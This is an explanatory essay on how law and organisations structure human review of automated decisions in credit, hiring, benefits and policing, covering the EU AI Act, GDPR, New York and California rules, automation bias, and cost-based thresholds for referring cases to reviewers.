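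This definition is more useful than "meaningful" because a company can check it before building a workflow. But a clerk can have knowledge, information and authority and still have only 30 seconds per file, or a target that is harder to meet if she disagrees with the score. The requirement to analyse the information should exclude the clerk with 30 seconds. The clerk with the target may technically have authority that she can't use without putting her target at risk.

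### Definitions that employers apply to themselves

New York City employers that use certain automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor test them for bias each year, and must publish a summary and notify candidates. The law covers tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's discretion, which the city's rules define narrowly. An employer is covered if it relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

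A criterion's nominal weight is a poor guide to its influence. Suppose an employer rates applicants out of ten, giving equal weight to a software score and an interview score. The software's scores range from 1 to 10, but the interviewers give everyone between 6 and 8. The software can therefore move an applicant's total by up to 4.5 points and the interview by only one, so the software largely determines the ranking. Yet its nominal weight is no greater than the interview's, and the employer can reasonably conclude that the law doesn't apply.

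The employer also makes that judgement itself, using facts that candidates can't see. If its website has no audit, an outsider can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, doesn't use such a tool, or has decided that its recruiters have enough discretion. The law may therefore not cover a recruiter who follows the software 99% of the time, because the employer's policy says that she weighs the score equally with her own impression.

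The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring and credit scoring. Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they do not materially influence decisions. Software that only sorts incoming documents into folders might qualify.

The Act's exemption is never available for a system that profiles people, so the vendor of such a system cannot use it by arguing that the score is only advice and influences nothing. The bureau's credit score profiles people because it evaluates their finances from personal data. The system therefore remains high-risk whether the clerk reviews the score carefully, carelessly or not at all. This rule is simpler to apply than either of the tests for the clerk. A separate law on AI, adopted in July 2026, postponed the duties for hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December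 2027, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026).

### What each test rewards

How a law defines a decision affects how companies organize their work. Suppose the lender receives 100,000 applications a year. A clerk who spends ten seconds on each needs about 280 hours, while ten minutes each would take nearly 16,700 hours, or about ten full-time jobs. If inspectors accept any human signature, the lender can avoid Article 22 for a sixtieth of the cost of real review. The rule against token review prevents this only if someone checks how the clerk works.

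A test based on the score's influence is harder for a lender to avoid by having a clerk sign off, since a clerk who always agrees doesn't weaken the link between the score and the refusal. But the test can also apply to a lender that takes its review seriously.

| How the clerk comes to agree 99% of the time | Test of human involvement | Test of the score's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms each recommendation within seconds | Automated | The score is probably a decision |
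| Reads each file, but defers to the score | Probably human | The score is probably a decision |
| Reads each file and reaches the same answer independently | Human | Depends on whether agreement counts as reliance |

The tests differ most in the second row, where the SCHUFA approach has an advantage. If the clerk defers to the score because she assumes the bureau knows best, the bureau is the right place to look for an explanation. It can see which data produced the score, and when it corrects an error, the correction reaches every lender. A law that applied only to the clerk would leave the applicant arguing with someone who can't explain the score.

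The third row shows the drawback. Careful clerks will agree with an excellent model more often than with a poor one, so a court that treated agreement as reliance would put the bureau with the better model under stricter rules. Lenders might also respond to an influence test by adding criteria that look important on paper but rarely change the result, as New York's employers can by adding an interview.

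Under Britain's approach, a lender that is allowed to automate its refusals has less reason to employ a clerk just to sign them, and can openly say that software made the decision. But most applicants will get a human decision only if they ask for one. As in Michigan, many people with good grounds to object may never do so.

In the EU, both tests can apply to the same refusal. The lender is responsible if its clerk's review is token, and the bureau is responsible if the lender draws strongly on the bureau's score. The GDPR also requires companies to be able to show that they comply, as the CJEU noted. A lender that says its clerk decides should therefore be able to produce evidence, such as records of what she read before refusing someone and how often she lends to people with low scores.

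## What must an organisation do once human review is required?

If the law requires the lender to have a person review its refusals, the lender still has to choose and train a clerk, decide how many files she handles, and buy software that shows her enough information to disagree with the score. The EU's AI Act divides this work between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The Act's rules on human oversight cover high-risk systems, including the bureau's credit score.

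### What the AI Act asks of each party

Article 14 applies mainly to the provider. Under the wording in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. It can build safeguards into the software, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The lender's clerk must then be able, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate", to:

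- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 doesn't oblige the clerk to use any of these powers, and it doesn't say how much time she must have.

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. The lender must choose people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. An inspector could reasonably read "support" as including enough time for review. But the article also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources, and a lender could cite this to defend a heavy caseload.

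According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must also monitor the system, tell people when it helps make decisions about them, and keep its logs for at least six months. Six months is short because people may learn of a decision years later, as Kristen Mendyk did in Michigan. By then, a lender that had deleted its logs after six months would have little to show someone who complained.

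The Act is stricter about software that identifies people at a distance, for instance by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. Green reports that Detroit's police chief admitted his department's facial recognition system was wrong 96% of the time. At that rate, 1,000 matches would include 40 correct ones and 960 mistakes. An officer who accepted every correct match and caught 90% of the mistakes would approve 40 correct matches and 96 wrong ones, so only 29% of her approvals would be right.

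A second, equally accurate officer whose mistakes were unrelated to the first's would cut the 96 to about 10, and 81% of the approved matches would then be correct. If the same lookalikes fooled both officers, the second check would catch no further errors. EU or national law can also waive the two-person rule as disproportionate for police, border and migration authorities, so the check may be missing where a false match could lead to an arrest.

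### When the duties begin

The amending regulation of July 2026 postponed duties including those in Articles 14 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for hiring, credit and other stand-alone systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. According to the regulation's preamble, on EUR-Lex, the reason was delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the Commission wanted the start date to depend on when the standards were ready, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates.

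Some systems will remain exempt even after the deadline. If a vendor lawfully sells one unit of a system before then, it can keep supplying that system without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change. A lender could therefore keep using an old scoring system that gives its clerk none of the help Article 14 describes. But lenders need to update credit models from time to time, so many would probably lose this exemption eventually.

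Deployers already have a weaker duty to take steps to support the "AI literacy" of staff who operate AI systems, but under the amended Act nobody has to reach a particular level.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 lets a person ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. According to RGPD's online copy, *Article 86*, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

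Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right doesn't depend on showing that the clerk's review was token, so it could help a rejected borrower whose application a clerk really did consider. But the borrower has to ask the lender, which may not know how the bureau calculated the score, as in the SCHUFA case. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. A lender that doesn't know how the score was calculated couldn't give such an explanation.

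It's also unclear whether anyone can use the right to an explanation yet. The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* postpones Articles 14 and 26 but not Article 86, which has therefore applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a credit score as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A lender that refused to explain a decision today could argue that no system yet counts as high-risk.

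### When a person must decide, and what she must check

Canada's federal government requires more human involvement when the stakes are higher. Green quotes the 2021 version of its Directive on Automated Decision-Making. If a decision is likely to have a "high" or "very high" impact, the agency must include specific points at which people can intervene, and a person must make the final decision. This reserves officials' time for the cases where mistakes do most harm. However, a person won't necessarily make a high-impact decision better than an algorithm would. Bail decisions matter a great deal, and most of the judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied made them worse by overriding the algorithm.

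California has given reviewers a more definite task. On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, a law on automated discipline and dismissal that takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains that an employer may not rely solely on software, but may rely on it primarily if a person corroborates the result. An Associated Press story, ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), describes the law too broadly, as a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone.

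If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it to punish the employee. This is stricter than letting a reviewer override the output, because the employer can't act on a recommendation unless the reviewer finds support for it. Laws that require a doctor to review insurance denials often specify who must do the review, but Cigna's 1.2-second reviews suggest that specifying the reviewer does little unless the law also specifies what the doctor must check.

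The reviewer can corroborate the output with other evidence, such as personnel files and witness interviews, but the weak point is that she can also use the data that produced it. Suppose software recommends firing a warehouse employee because her badge records show 30 late arrivals. A manager who checks the same records will find the same 30, even if the badge reader's clock is wrong. Security video or a conversation with the employee would be a better test.

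The penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper investigation took a manager seven hours at $75 an hour, it would cost $525, so an employer that feared only the fine could save money by skipping the investigation. But the state's Labor Commissioner can also seek remedies such as giving the employee her job back, which could cost the employer much more.

The employer must tell the employee that it relied primarily on software, that a person corroborated the result, and whom to contact for more information. The employee can also ask for a description of the data about her that the software used. Earlier drafts would also have given workers a copy of the previous 12 months of data, let them sue for damages themselves, and covered "deactivation", the usual term for removing a driver from a platform such as Uber. The final version also replaced "worker" with "employee", so it may not help drivers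 who work as independent contractors. A California State Assembly committee analysis described the bill as a narrower version of one that the governor vetoed in 2025.

### Can people do what the rules ask?

Green argues that human reviewers mostly can't provide the oversight that policies expect of them. Of the 41 policies he surveyed, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement. Those 7 expect reviewers to be free to disagree with the software, to understand it, and to consider all the other relevant information. Article 14 of the EU AI Act has much the same aims. Green finds little evidence that meeting any of these conditions improves decisions.

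Reviewers who are free to disagree with the software often do so in the wrong cases, as the bail studies found. In several experiments, explanations meant to help people understand the software did not help them use its predictions. Some people became more willing to follow wrong recommendations, even when the explanation had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. Another study found that people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing its errors.

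Warnings about automation bias don't solve the problem either. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the system. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

He thinks the task contains a basic contradiction. An organisation adopts software because it predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to find the software's mistakes. Judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one.

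The evidence has become more mixed since Green published this in 2022. He already acknowledged the success of Allegheny County's hotline workers, and later studies found some bail judges who did better than the algorithm. People can therefore sometimes oversee algorithms effectively, but Green is right that legislators shouldn't assume they will. None of the policies he surveyed required anyone to test human oversight before using the algorithm.

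### Approving a bad tool

Green also objects that promising human oversight makes it easier to adopt a tool that nobody should use. His main example is the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced to six years in prison after citing his COMPAS scores. Loomis objected that he could not examine the secret formula. The state's supreme court allowed judges to use the scores as long as they didn't determine the sentence and came with a warning about the tool's limits.

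Green finds this reasoning circular. A judge has no reason to look at a score that can't change the sentence, and a score can only improve sentences by changing some of them.

*Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023) also points out that a judge who doesn't know the reasons for a score can't tell how much weight to give it. For example, one COMPAS assessment takes employment into account. A judge who sees a high score and then treats the defendant's unemployment as a further reason for a long sentence may be counting the same fact twice.

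The chapter argues that supervision can't make up for an unfit tool. One of its examples is the Opioid Risk Tool, a questionnaire that doctors use to predict whether a patient will misuse opioid painkillers. It gives a woman extra points if she was sexually abused as a child. Its designer meant it to identify patients who needed closer observation, but some doctors have used it to refuse or withdraw treatment. A reviewer who checks the arithmetic won't help a woman in severe pain whose score is high because she was abused. Someone has to change the questionnaire, or doctors have to stop using it to deny treatment.

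### Who takes the blame

When an unfit tool causes harm, the reviewer is often the easiest person to blame. Green cites Elish (2019), who describes how the people operating a system take the blame for failures that more powerful people built into it.

In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Their investigation may well have been careless, but they hadn't chosen the software. The chief kept using a system that he said was nearly always wrong, so a few careless investigations were predictable.

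The same could happen to the lender's clerk. Article 26 requires the lender to give her authority, but if she has 30 seconds per file, that authority mostly makes her responsible for mistakes she had no time to find.

### Testing the oversight first

Green would require an agency to justify a tool before adopting it for high-stakes decisions. The agency would first rule out uses that are unacceptable however accurate the software is. Green includes police use of facial recognition among these, though many police forces would disagree. For other uses, the agency would assess how much the decision depends on individual circumstances and how far it can trust the algorithm. Trust requires tests showing that the algorithm is accurate and fair at this particular task, a good measure of the outcome, and access to the code and training data, with a stricter standard when the stakes are higher.

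| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm is not trustworthy** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide without the algorithm |
| **Algorithm is trustworthy** | The algorithm decides most or all cases | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

At the benefit agency, software could decide whether a claim form is complete. An officer should decide whether a claimant meant to deceive the agency, because that depends on the claimant's circumstances. Officers should see a score only if it improves their decisions.

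The agency would run experiments to find out whether the score improves officers' decisions. It could start with members of the public, who are cheap to recruit and can reveal obvious problems, and then test officers on realistic cases. If officers did no better with the score than without it, the agency would not adopt the tool. If they did better, it would publish its evidence and seek approval from the public or an elected body. City departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, already need the city council's approval for surveillance technology, which comes after a published report and a public meeting. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how officers used the score, including whether they overrode it more often for one racial group than another.

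Under this system, Michigan's unemployment agency would have had to explain publicly why it treated an unanswered questionnaire as proof of fraud, which might have stopped MiDAS before the agency used it to accuse anyone.

The process has drawbacks. Laboratory experiments can mislead, since officers may behave differently with a real backlog and a real manager. An elected body can approve a harmful tool. A good tool might wait years for approval while officials keep using a worse, untested procedure. Green's default of leaving decisions to people makes most sense where those people already decide reasonably well, so the agency should publish their error rate too.

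### Why keep a named reviewer?

Reviewers may be useful even if they rarely catch a model's errors. A person affected by a decision needs someone to talk to, and some cases call for mercy or common sense instead of a better prediction. Green himself doesn't want algorithms to operate alone in most high-stakes decisions.

An official with the power to pause a debt would have helped people who called Michigan's collections unit to dispute a fraud finding, even if she was no better than MiDAS at detecting fraud. An officer could also give a claimant more time because her child was in hospital when the form was due. An experiment that measured only how well officers predicted fraud would not measure the value of this help.

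This is a good reason to keep a reviewer, provided she can change the outcome. California requires employers to name a contact person, but that person only has to provide information, not hear appeals. Keeping a reviewer is also compatible with Green's proposal, because an agency could test its tool before adopting it and still give every claimant the name of someone who can reconsider the decision. To avoid making that official a scapegoat, the agency could also publish the name of the manager who approved the tool and its threshold.

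### What an inspector could check

Companies asked about human oversight tend to produce an organisational chart, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. The chart shows who is responsible for oversight, but not whether that person is able to carry it out.

An inspector could start by calculating how much time staff have for each review. Suppose the lender receives 100,000 applications a year and has three clerks, each with 1,500 hours a year for reviews. If they review every application, they have an average of 2.7 minutes for each. If software approves the high scorers and the clerks review only the 20,000 low scorers, they have 13.5 minutes. The inspector therefore needs to know which applications reach the clerks, and should compare these averages with the individual review times in the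 system's logs, because thousands of refusals could have taken ten seconds each even if the average was 13.5 minutes.

Override records are more useful if they show what happened after each override. The inspector could ask how often managers reversed the clerks' overrides, and whether clerks who made more overrides received worse appraisals. Interviews with clerks who have left may also help, since they have less to lose by describing the pressure they were under.

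The lender should also be able to show how its clerks perform on planted errors, using enough errors to give a reliable estimate. If the clerks catch eight out of ten, their true rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%. If they catch 40 out of 50, the range narrows to between 66% and 90%. The errors should resemble the model's real mistakes, because a clerk who notices a birth date in 1850 may still miss a debt that belongs to someone else.

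Finally, the inspector could ask a clerk to override a refusal in a test account and follow the application until the lender issues an offer. If a later automatic check refuses it again, the clerk does not have the authority that Article 26 requires.

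## Where does a human decision point belong, and what makes it work?

If the lender in the last example let software approve the high scorers, its clerks could spend 13.5 minutes on each remaining file instead of 2.7. Reviewers' time is limited, so an organisation that wants careful review of some cases has to work out which others can do without it.

### When a score can act alone

A spam filter moves messages to a junk folder without anyone checking them, and few people would want that to change. If it hides a newsletter by mistake, the reader can get it back with one click. Paying someone to check each message first would cost more than the mistakes do, delay all the mail and let a stranger read it.

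Waiting for an analyst to review suspected card fraud gives the thief time to spend more. Suppose 20% of a bank's fraud flags are right, and a thief will spend another $1,000 before an analyst can look at the case. Waiting then costs an average of $200 per flag. If the bank blocks the card at once and an honest customer can unblock it by answering a text message, perhaps $5 worth of trouble, blocking costs an average of $4. But if the customer has to go three days without a card, and we put that at $300, blocking costs an average of $240 and the bank should wait for the analyst. The model is equally accurate in both cases, so whether it should act alone depends on how quickly the customer can undo the block.

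For software to act before a person reviews its decision, whoever is affected must find out promptly what it did, be able to get it reversed quickly, and suffer no lasting effect before someone has checked. Even a spam filter can fail the first condition if it hides a job offer the reader wasn't expecting and deletes it a month later. Michigan's fraud system failed all three. An organisation should also count mistakes per person, because a blocked card is a small nuisance once a year but not once a week.

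It may be safe to automate one action but not its opposite. A benefit agency that automatically pays claims with low scores may lose some money, but automatically refusing claims with high scores could leave an honest claimant with nothing to live on.

### The referral band

A model that can decline a case and pass it on has what statisticians call a reject option. *Classification with Reject Option* traces the idea to work by C. K. Chow in 1957. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule for a choice between two labels. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and *c* for declining, the model should decline whenever the probability of either label lies between *c* and 1 − *c*. With *c* at 0.2, it answers only when that probability is below 20% or above 80%.

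Chow's rule treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but an agency can derive a version for unequal costs in the same way as the cost-based threshold. Let *p* again be the chance that a claim is fraudulent. Wrongly stopping a payment costs 9, missing a fraud costs 1, and a review costs 0.3 in staff time and delay. Assume for now that the reviewer is always right. The expected costs are:

- pay: *p*
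- stop the payment: 9 × (1 − *p*)
- refer to a person: 0.3

Paying is cheaper than referring when *p* is below 0.3. Stopping is cheaper than referring when 9 × (1 − *p*) is below 0.3, or when *p* is above about 0.97. The agency should therefore refer claims with *p* between 0.3 and about 0.97, pay those below that range and stop those above it. Without reviewers, it would pay every claim up to 0.9.

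At 0.9, paying and stopping both have an expected cost of 0.9, and a reviewer helps most there. If a review cost more than 0.9, it wouldn't be worth having even at that point. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) proves the general result for medical cases: once a review costs more than a certain amount, the band is empty and software should make every decision.

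Up to 3% of the claimants above the upper limit of 0.97 are honest, but by this calculation their payments should be stopped without review because reviewing every claim in that range would cost more. This is acceptable only if the figure of 9 reflects the harm honest claimants suffer from losing the money, and if a score of 0.97 really means a 97% probability. The law may also require human review. An agency could reasonably use only the lower limit and have an officer examine every claim it proposes to stop.

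The band of scores sent for review will miss some cases that need a person. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases from novel ones. A model trained on no claims under a new benefit rule may still give one a confident score of 0.05, so the agency needs a separate check for claims unlike those in the training data.

### When the reviewer makes mistakes

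Real reviewers are sometimes wrong. If an officer gets 5% of cases wrong, whether the claimant is honest or not, referring a claim costs

0.3 + 0.05 × *p* + 0.05 × 9 × (1 − *p*).

Comparing this with the costs of paying and stopping gives a narrower band, and it shrinks further as the officer gets worse.

| Officer's error rate | Refer claims scoring between |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 and 0.97 |
| 5% | 0.54 and 0.96 |
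| 10% | 0.67 and 0.95 |
| 20% | 0.81 and 0.93 |
| One-third or more | No claims |

The lower limit moves most because more of the claimants near it are honest, and wrongly stopping an honest claimant causes nine units of harm. A claim with a score of 0.4 is worth sending to a reviewer who makes no mistakes, but not to one who is wrong 5% of the time.

Whether a person should review a prediction also depends on how much money an error could lose. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a rule for software that reads figures from invoices and bank statements. Review is worthwhile when the probability that the software is right is below 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*, where *r* is the error rate that remains after review, *c* the cost of a review and *L* the loss from an error. If a review costs $6 and leaves 5% of cases wrong, a figure that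 could cause a $600 loss is worth checking when that probability is below 94%. The threshold falls to 65% for a $20 loss, and a figure that could cause only a $6 loss is never worth checking.

Doctors use the same reasoning to decide whether to order a test. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) describes Pauker and Kassirer's method, which sets two limits on the chance of disease. Below the lower limit, even a positive test wouldn't justify treatment, and above the upper one, even a negative test wouldn't justify withholding it. In one study, researchers estimated these limits from doctors' choices in hypothetical cases of hospital patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. For a stable patient, a test was useful if the chance of tuberculosis was between about 8% and 97%. For an unstable patient, the range was 0.08% to 23%,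 because the danger of leaving the disease untreated made doctors willing to treat on much weaker evidence.

### Finding the cases where a person can help

Chow's rule accounts for how uncertain the model is but not for whether the reviewer would do better. If the agency's model is right about 70% of claims with foreign documents and 85% of claims from self-employed people, Chow's rule sends officers the claims with foreign documents first. But if officers are right about only 65% of those and 95% of the self-employed claims, the agency should send them the self-employed claims first.

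Learning-to-defer methods train software to make this comparison. According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most of them involve one model and one expert, and learn when to refer a case to the expert from past cases with known answers and the expert's decisions. An agency may have few such cases because it seldom learns whether the people it refused were honest. The learned rule may also go out of date as officers leave or improve.

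Even when a person knows more than the model, consulting them has no value unless their view could change which action is best. In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar prove that the value of consulting a person equals the expected loss from sticking with the model's action after hearing the person's view, which they call boundary regret.

Suppose the agency, which still stops payments above 0.9, has two claims to review. The first has a score of 0.40. After telephoning the claimant, an officer will put the chance of fraud at either 0 or 0.80, with equal probability. She will learn a great deal, but the agency will pay the claim either way, so the call is worth nothing. The second claim has a score of 0.88, and a call will move it to either 0.78 or 0.98, again with equal probability. Without the call, the agency pays the claim, at an expected cost of 0.88. With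 it, the agency pays half the time at an expected cost of 0.78 and stops the payment half the time at an expected cost of 0.18, for an average of 0.48. The call saves 0.40, more than the 0.3 it costs, although the officer learns much less from it than from the first call.

Shah and his co-authors tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays, using a model and five radiologists who each looked for five conditions. When false alarms and missed diagnoses counted as equally bad, the radiologists who most improved the model's predictions also tended to most improve its decisions. When false alarms counted as five times as bad as missed diagnoses, this pattern disappeared. In 18 of the 25 combinations of radiologist and condition, consulting the radiologist had no estimated value for any image.

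The radiologists then saw only a tenth of the images. With equal costs, choosing images by boundary regret improved the results almost twice as much as choosing those where a radiologist would add most to the prediction. Simply choosing the images closest to the threshold achieved about 84% of the gain. This is encouraging for an organisation that can't model its reviewers, though the study used old images and took the majority view of the other radiologists as the right answer.

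*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to the model's own uncertainty. American hospitals discard many donated kidneys because it takes too long to find a patient who will accept them. The researchers' system recommends looking outside the normal waiting-list order if the chance that one of the first 100 offers will succeed is below two-thirds. It makes a recommendation only if the whole margin of error is on one side of that threshold. An estimate of 60% would be enough if the margin ran from 55% to 65%, but not if it ran from 50% to 70%. The system settled 93.5% of 21,574 test cases and deferred the rest to a more complex model, so it remains unknown whether doctors would have handled the deferred cases well.

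### More cases than reviewers can handle

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims a month and has four reviewers, each with 120 working hours a month. At 15 minutes a case, they can review 1,920 claims, or 19% of the total. If 3,000 claims fall inside the referral band, reviewing them takes 750 hours, and the reviewers have only 480. The agency can hire three more reviewers, process claims more slowly, or act on fewer cases.

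Slowing down helps with a temporary surge. But if 3,000 referrals arrive every month, the backlog grows by 1,080 a month and reaches almost 13,000 after a year. The agency could instead cut each review to 9.6 minutes, but officers would probably make more mistakes, and some claims would then no longer be worth reviewing. It could also act on fewer cases, by stopping only payments that an officer has examined and paying the rest.

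The agency then has to choose which 1,920 claims to examine. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) shows how to set both limits of the band under a fixed review budget. To make the fewest mistakes, reviewers should see the cases closest to 0.5. With our agency's costs, however, the most valuable reviews are around 0.9. A perfect review saves 0.85 at a score of 0.85, but only 0.5 at a score of 0.5. In the paper's simulations, which assumed that reviewers never make mistakes, extra review eventually brought little benefit. A real office would probably reach that point sooner.

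Every referral also delays the cases behind it. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) prove that the best rule for referring cases therefore changes with the length of the queue. They tested an algorithm based on this rule on mathematics and medical questions, using simulated experts who were always right. When the experts couldn't keep up, it did better than an algorithm that ignored the queue. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) goes further by letting the reviewer's accuracy change with the amount of work already done.

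If a benefit office's limit for review moves with its workload, the same claim might get a review on a quiet Tuesday but not on a busy Friday. That is tolerable if the agency pays the claims it has no time to review, and perhaps checks some later, but it would be very hard to defend if the agency stopped those claims instead.

### Making people think before they see the score

Even when the right cases reach a reviewer, the screen's design can make her more likely to accept the system's recommendation. Cognitive forcing functions are design features that interrupt this tendency, for example by having her record her own judgement before she sees the score.

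Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran the best-known trial, reported in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI, which identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time, suggested replacements. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

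| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs made people less likely to follow a wrong suggestion, but when the AI was wrong, those people still did much worse than people who had no AI. Across all the meals, people using the forcing designs were no more accurate than people who saw the suggestion at once. Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. People tended to do worse on the AI's mistakes when they liked and trusted the system more, so a satisfaction survey could lead an employer to choose the wrong design. The trial found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, so it doesn't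 show that deciding first is better than a pause.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three forcing designs all failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding thinking. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that asking users for feedback brought no significant improvement, and that having the AI ask them questions made them engage more but trust it less. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested a similar exercise on doctors diagnosing simulated cases without AI. The doctors believed it helped, but it didn't make their diagnoses more accurate.

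Making an AI's answer easy to check may work better than making it harder to see. *AI Watchdog* also describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than solving the problem. In the two experiments in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people who saw part of an explanation accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw none, and people who saw a full explanation accepted fewer still. Lonkar suggests showing each figure on screen beside the part of the document it came from, so a reviewer can spot a missing minus sign at a glance.

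Forcing designs also take time. A 30-second wait on 1,920 cases uses 16 of the team's 480 hours. If recording a first judgement adds two minutes to each case, the team can handle 1,694 cases a month, a loss of 226. Even if the decisions don't improve, the agency can use the recorded judgements to see how often the score changed an officer's mind and, where the truth later comes out, whether the change was right.

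### Reasons and fresh evidence

If officers must give a reason when they agree with the software as well as when they override it, agreeing no longer saves them time. I know of no trial that tests this rule on its own, and officers may defeat it by pasting in the same sentence every time. A useful reason names something in the file, such as a payslip that matches the employer's figures.

Requiring a reason for every item suits some kinds of review better than others. It will keep reviewers from looking for patterns of error across a large batch. In AI-marking workshops run by Faas and colleagues, participants designed their own screens, and two of the four groups left out the accept button for individual answers because it drew them back into marking. But when reviewers are deciding whether someone loses an income, they should give a reason for each case.

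Requiring evidence that doesn't come from the score has better support. The hotline workers and bail judges who improved on an algorithm seem to have done it with facts the algorithm lacked, and a detective learns more from phone records than from looking again at the face the software matched. Consider a claim with a score of 0.7, meaning a 70% chance of fraud. If an officer only rereads the form that produced the score, the chance is still 70%. Suppose the employer's payroll would contradict 80% of fraudulent claimants but only 2% of honest ones. If she calls the employer, the chance of fraud rises to 99% if the payroll contradicts the claim and falls to 32% if it doesn't, and she can decide what to do in either case.

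### Testing the reviewers and auditing the rest

An agency that plants wrong recommendations to test its officers should plant some right ones too. Otherwise an officer who rejects everything gets a perfect score. Suppose the model is right about 850 of 1,000 claims, and an officer catches 90% of its mistakes but also overturns 30% of its correct recommendations. She leaves 15 mistakes and adds 255, so the agency ends up with 270 mistakes instead of the 150 the model would have made alone.

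Lonkar proposes measuring both rates, how often reviewers disagree with each other, and how many cases they leave unresolved. His paper is theoretical, so it would be worth testing in the field whether planting errors makes reviewers more careful before anyone relies on it for that.

Planted errors can't reveal mistakes in cases that never reach a reviewer. Saketos and colleagues describe the risk for a system that keeps learning while in use. The system gets feedback only on the cases it refers, so a lucky early run can make it overconfident about a kind of case. It then stops referring those cases, and the error goes uncorrected. Their algorithm guards against this by assuming the worst about kinds of cases it has rarely checked. An agency with a fixed model can more simply investigate a random sample of claims on both sides of the threshold.

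Showing that errors are rare takes a long time. If the agency sets aside 5% of its reviewers' time, it can audit 96 claims a month, half of them automatic payments and half stopped claims. After a year with no errors among 576 automatic payments, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.5% were wrong. By Lonkar's calculation, showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 2,995 cases without an error. Both calculations require the cases to be independent. The agency learns little more from fifty claims affected by the same employer's payroll mistake than it would from one.

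### Holding the action until someone signs

Human approval can prevent harm only if it comes before the action takes effect. In Lonkar's design for financial documents, the software can't post a doubtful figure to the accounts until someone has resolved it. A benefit agency should likewise keep paying a claimant while an officer reviews a proposal to stop the payments, because suspending them during the review leaves the claimant without money. If nobody approves the proposal by the deadline, it should lapse.

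The best experimental evidence on requiring human approval comes from a different field. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested two versions of an AI system that carried out entire social science studies. In one, a person had to approve the research question, then the method before seeing the final results, and then publication. That version also used fixed code for the data work, while the other let the AI write its own. Serious failures fell from 72% of 100 runs in the other version to 16% in the version with human approval and fixed code.

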